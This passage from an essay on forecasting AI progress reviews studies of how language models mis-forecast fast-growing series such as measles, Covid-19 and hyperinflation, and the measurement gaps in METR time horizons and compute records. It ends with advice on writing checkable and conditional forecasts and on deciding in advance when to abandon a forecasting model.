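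The paper's own figures don't fully fit its explanation. In the 16-week measles forecasts, an average of only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. The upper estimates were usually too low, and the more capable models were closer to being right. But a few models had average scores above 100,000 cases, while some of the best scored about 400, so occasional enormous overestimates seem to matter more than a general tendency to overestimate. The measles result also depends heavily on the three models made by Mistral. Without them, the correlation halves to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

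Merrill and colleagues made a more controlled comparison within one family of models. They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On simulated epidemics, that training made the score at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. On straight-line series, it never made the score that much worse at the longest range.

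The models' reasoning often included the possibility that a trend could turn. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, its reasoning mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, with a median about seven million times too high. Warning models only that the trend might not continue did not help with Covid-19 or hyperinflation. Telling them that the measles figures came from a communicable disease reduced the problem, and naming the country and start date reversed it for Covid-19.

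### Using AI to forecast AI

AI capability also grows faster than linearly, and its trend may break, so a language model that extends METR's figures could make the same mistake. Merrill and colleagues did not test this, or any fast-growing series that kept growing, where high upper estimates could have helped. In 2025, high upper estimates of time horizons would have been more accurate than the seven-month trend. The most capable model in their study, Claude Opus 4.6, is well behind the best models now available.

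The study is therefore weak evidence about how well current models forecast AI capabilities, but it is a good reason not to choose a forecasting model by its general capability or its record on yes-or-no questions. A better way to choose is to test models on past series, including some whose trends broke and some whose trends held, and to score their full range of estimates.

Asking for forecasts in doublings instead of hours may also help, though the study did not test this. Exponential growth becomes a straight line when measured in doublings, and more capable models did well on straight lines.

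A forecast can include a high upper estimate without a large penalty if it gives that estimate a low probability. In the regime example, the CRPS penalty for including the fastest regime is proportional to the square of its probability. If the horizon turns out to be 272 hours, a 15% chance of 1,728 hours adds 0.15² × (1,728 − 272), or about 33 hours, to the score, while a 50% chance adds 364 hours.

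### Are the targets and instruments too unstable?

A more basic objection is that the quantities people forecast are too poorly defined and measured. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records were inadequate without strong extra assumptions.

He collected data on 62 AI systems, but only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. Companies had released no usable figure for the training compute of most closed models, including all the closed models from 2026 in his sample. The 35 models that anyone can download had compute estimates, but METR had not measured their time horizons. This is a serious gap for causal models, which require an estimate of how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

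Changes to the tests also make forecasting harder. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and the revised set from January 2026. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one. At that rate, a seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months without any change in the models. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.0 to 6.9 months, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The revision could account for part of the apparent speed-up, but not for a fall to 3.6 months.

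METR also supplied 73% of the quantitative results in the audit. Any flaw in its methods would affect all of these results, so they do not independently confirm one another. Costa chose the systems for his own analysis and warns that they are not a complete census, so these percentages may not hold for the whole field.

What forecasters are trying to predict can be even less stable than the measure they use to predict it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from RAND, describes a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before.

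The RAND review adds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, and that people with the same definitions and data still disagree. It suggests using forecasts mainly to work out which futures to prepare for. It still considers trends in computing power and investment informative about the near term.

These objections are strongest against forecasts of a single date for AGI and weaker against forecasts of next year's score on a particular version of a test. Costa concludes that forecasts should specify the measurements they depend on, not that forecasting is impossible.

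### Forecasts that can be checked

A forecast can be checked if it specifies an indicator, a date and a source, for example "METR will report a 50% horizon above 200 hours for a public model by 30 November 2027, on the tasks it used in November 2026". The forecaster should also say how the forecast will be judged if METR retires those tasks. Company records are another possible source, and OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to report indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

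Some of the most useful forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as technology allows. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2029 on that assumption, and a 10% chance if governments or companies deliberately slow down. If they think a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Anyone who disagrees can see which of the three numbers to dispute. A policymaker can see how much a slowdown would matter, which the 45% alone would not show. But if a slowdown happens, nobody can score the 60% forecast.

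Forecasts over short periods are less exposed to a break. After three months, the four regimes in the first table give horizons of 31, 36, 48 and 76 hours. The highest is about 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 35 times after a year. Results also arrive sooner, but each one is less informative. With the same factor-of-two errors as before, a reading of 76 hours after three months would raise the weight on the fastest regime only from 15% to 19%. A reading of 216 hours after six months, which is on the same path, would raise the weight to 35%. A forecaster who wants to notice a break sooner also needs other indicators, preferably from different organisations.

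Forecasters should also decide beforehand what would make them abandon a model. The RAND review suggests rethinking assumptions of slow progress if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. A forecaster can add a statistical trigger, such as two misses in four quarterly forecasts with 95% ranges. If the model were sound and the misses independent, this would happen about 1.4% of the time. In practice, one bad assumption can cause several misses in a row, so false alarms would be more common.

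The forecaster should choose a fallback at the same time, such as the latest figure with a wide range based on past changes. Otherwise, when the model fails, the forecaster may be tempted to adjust it until it fits the unexpected result.
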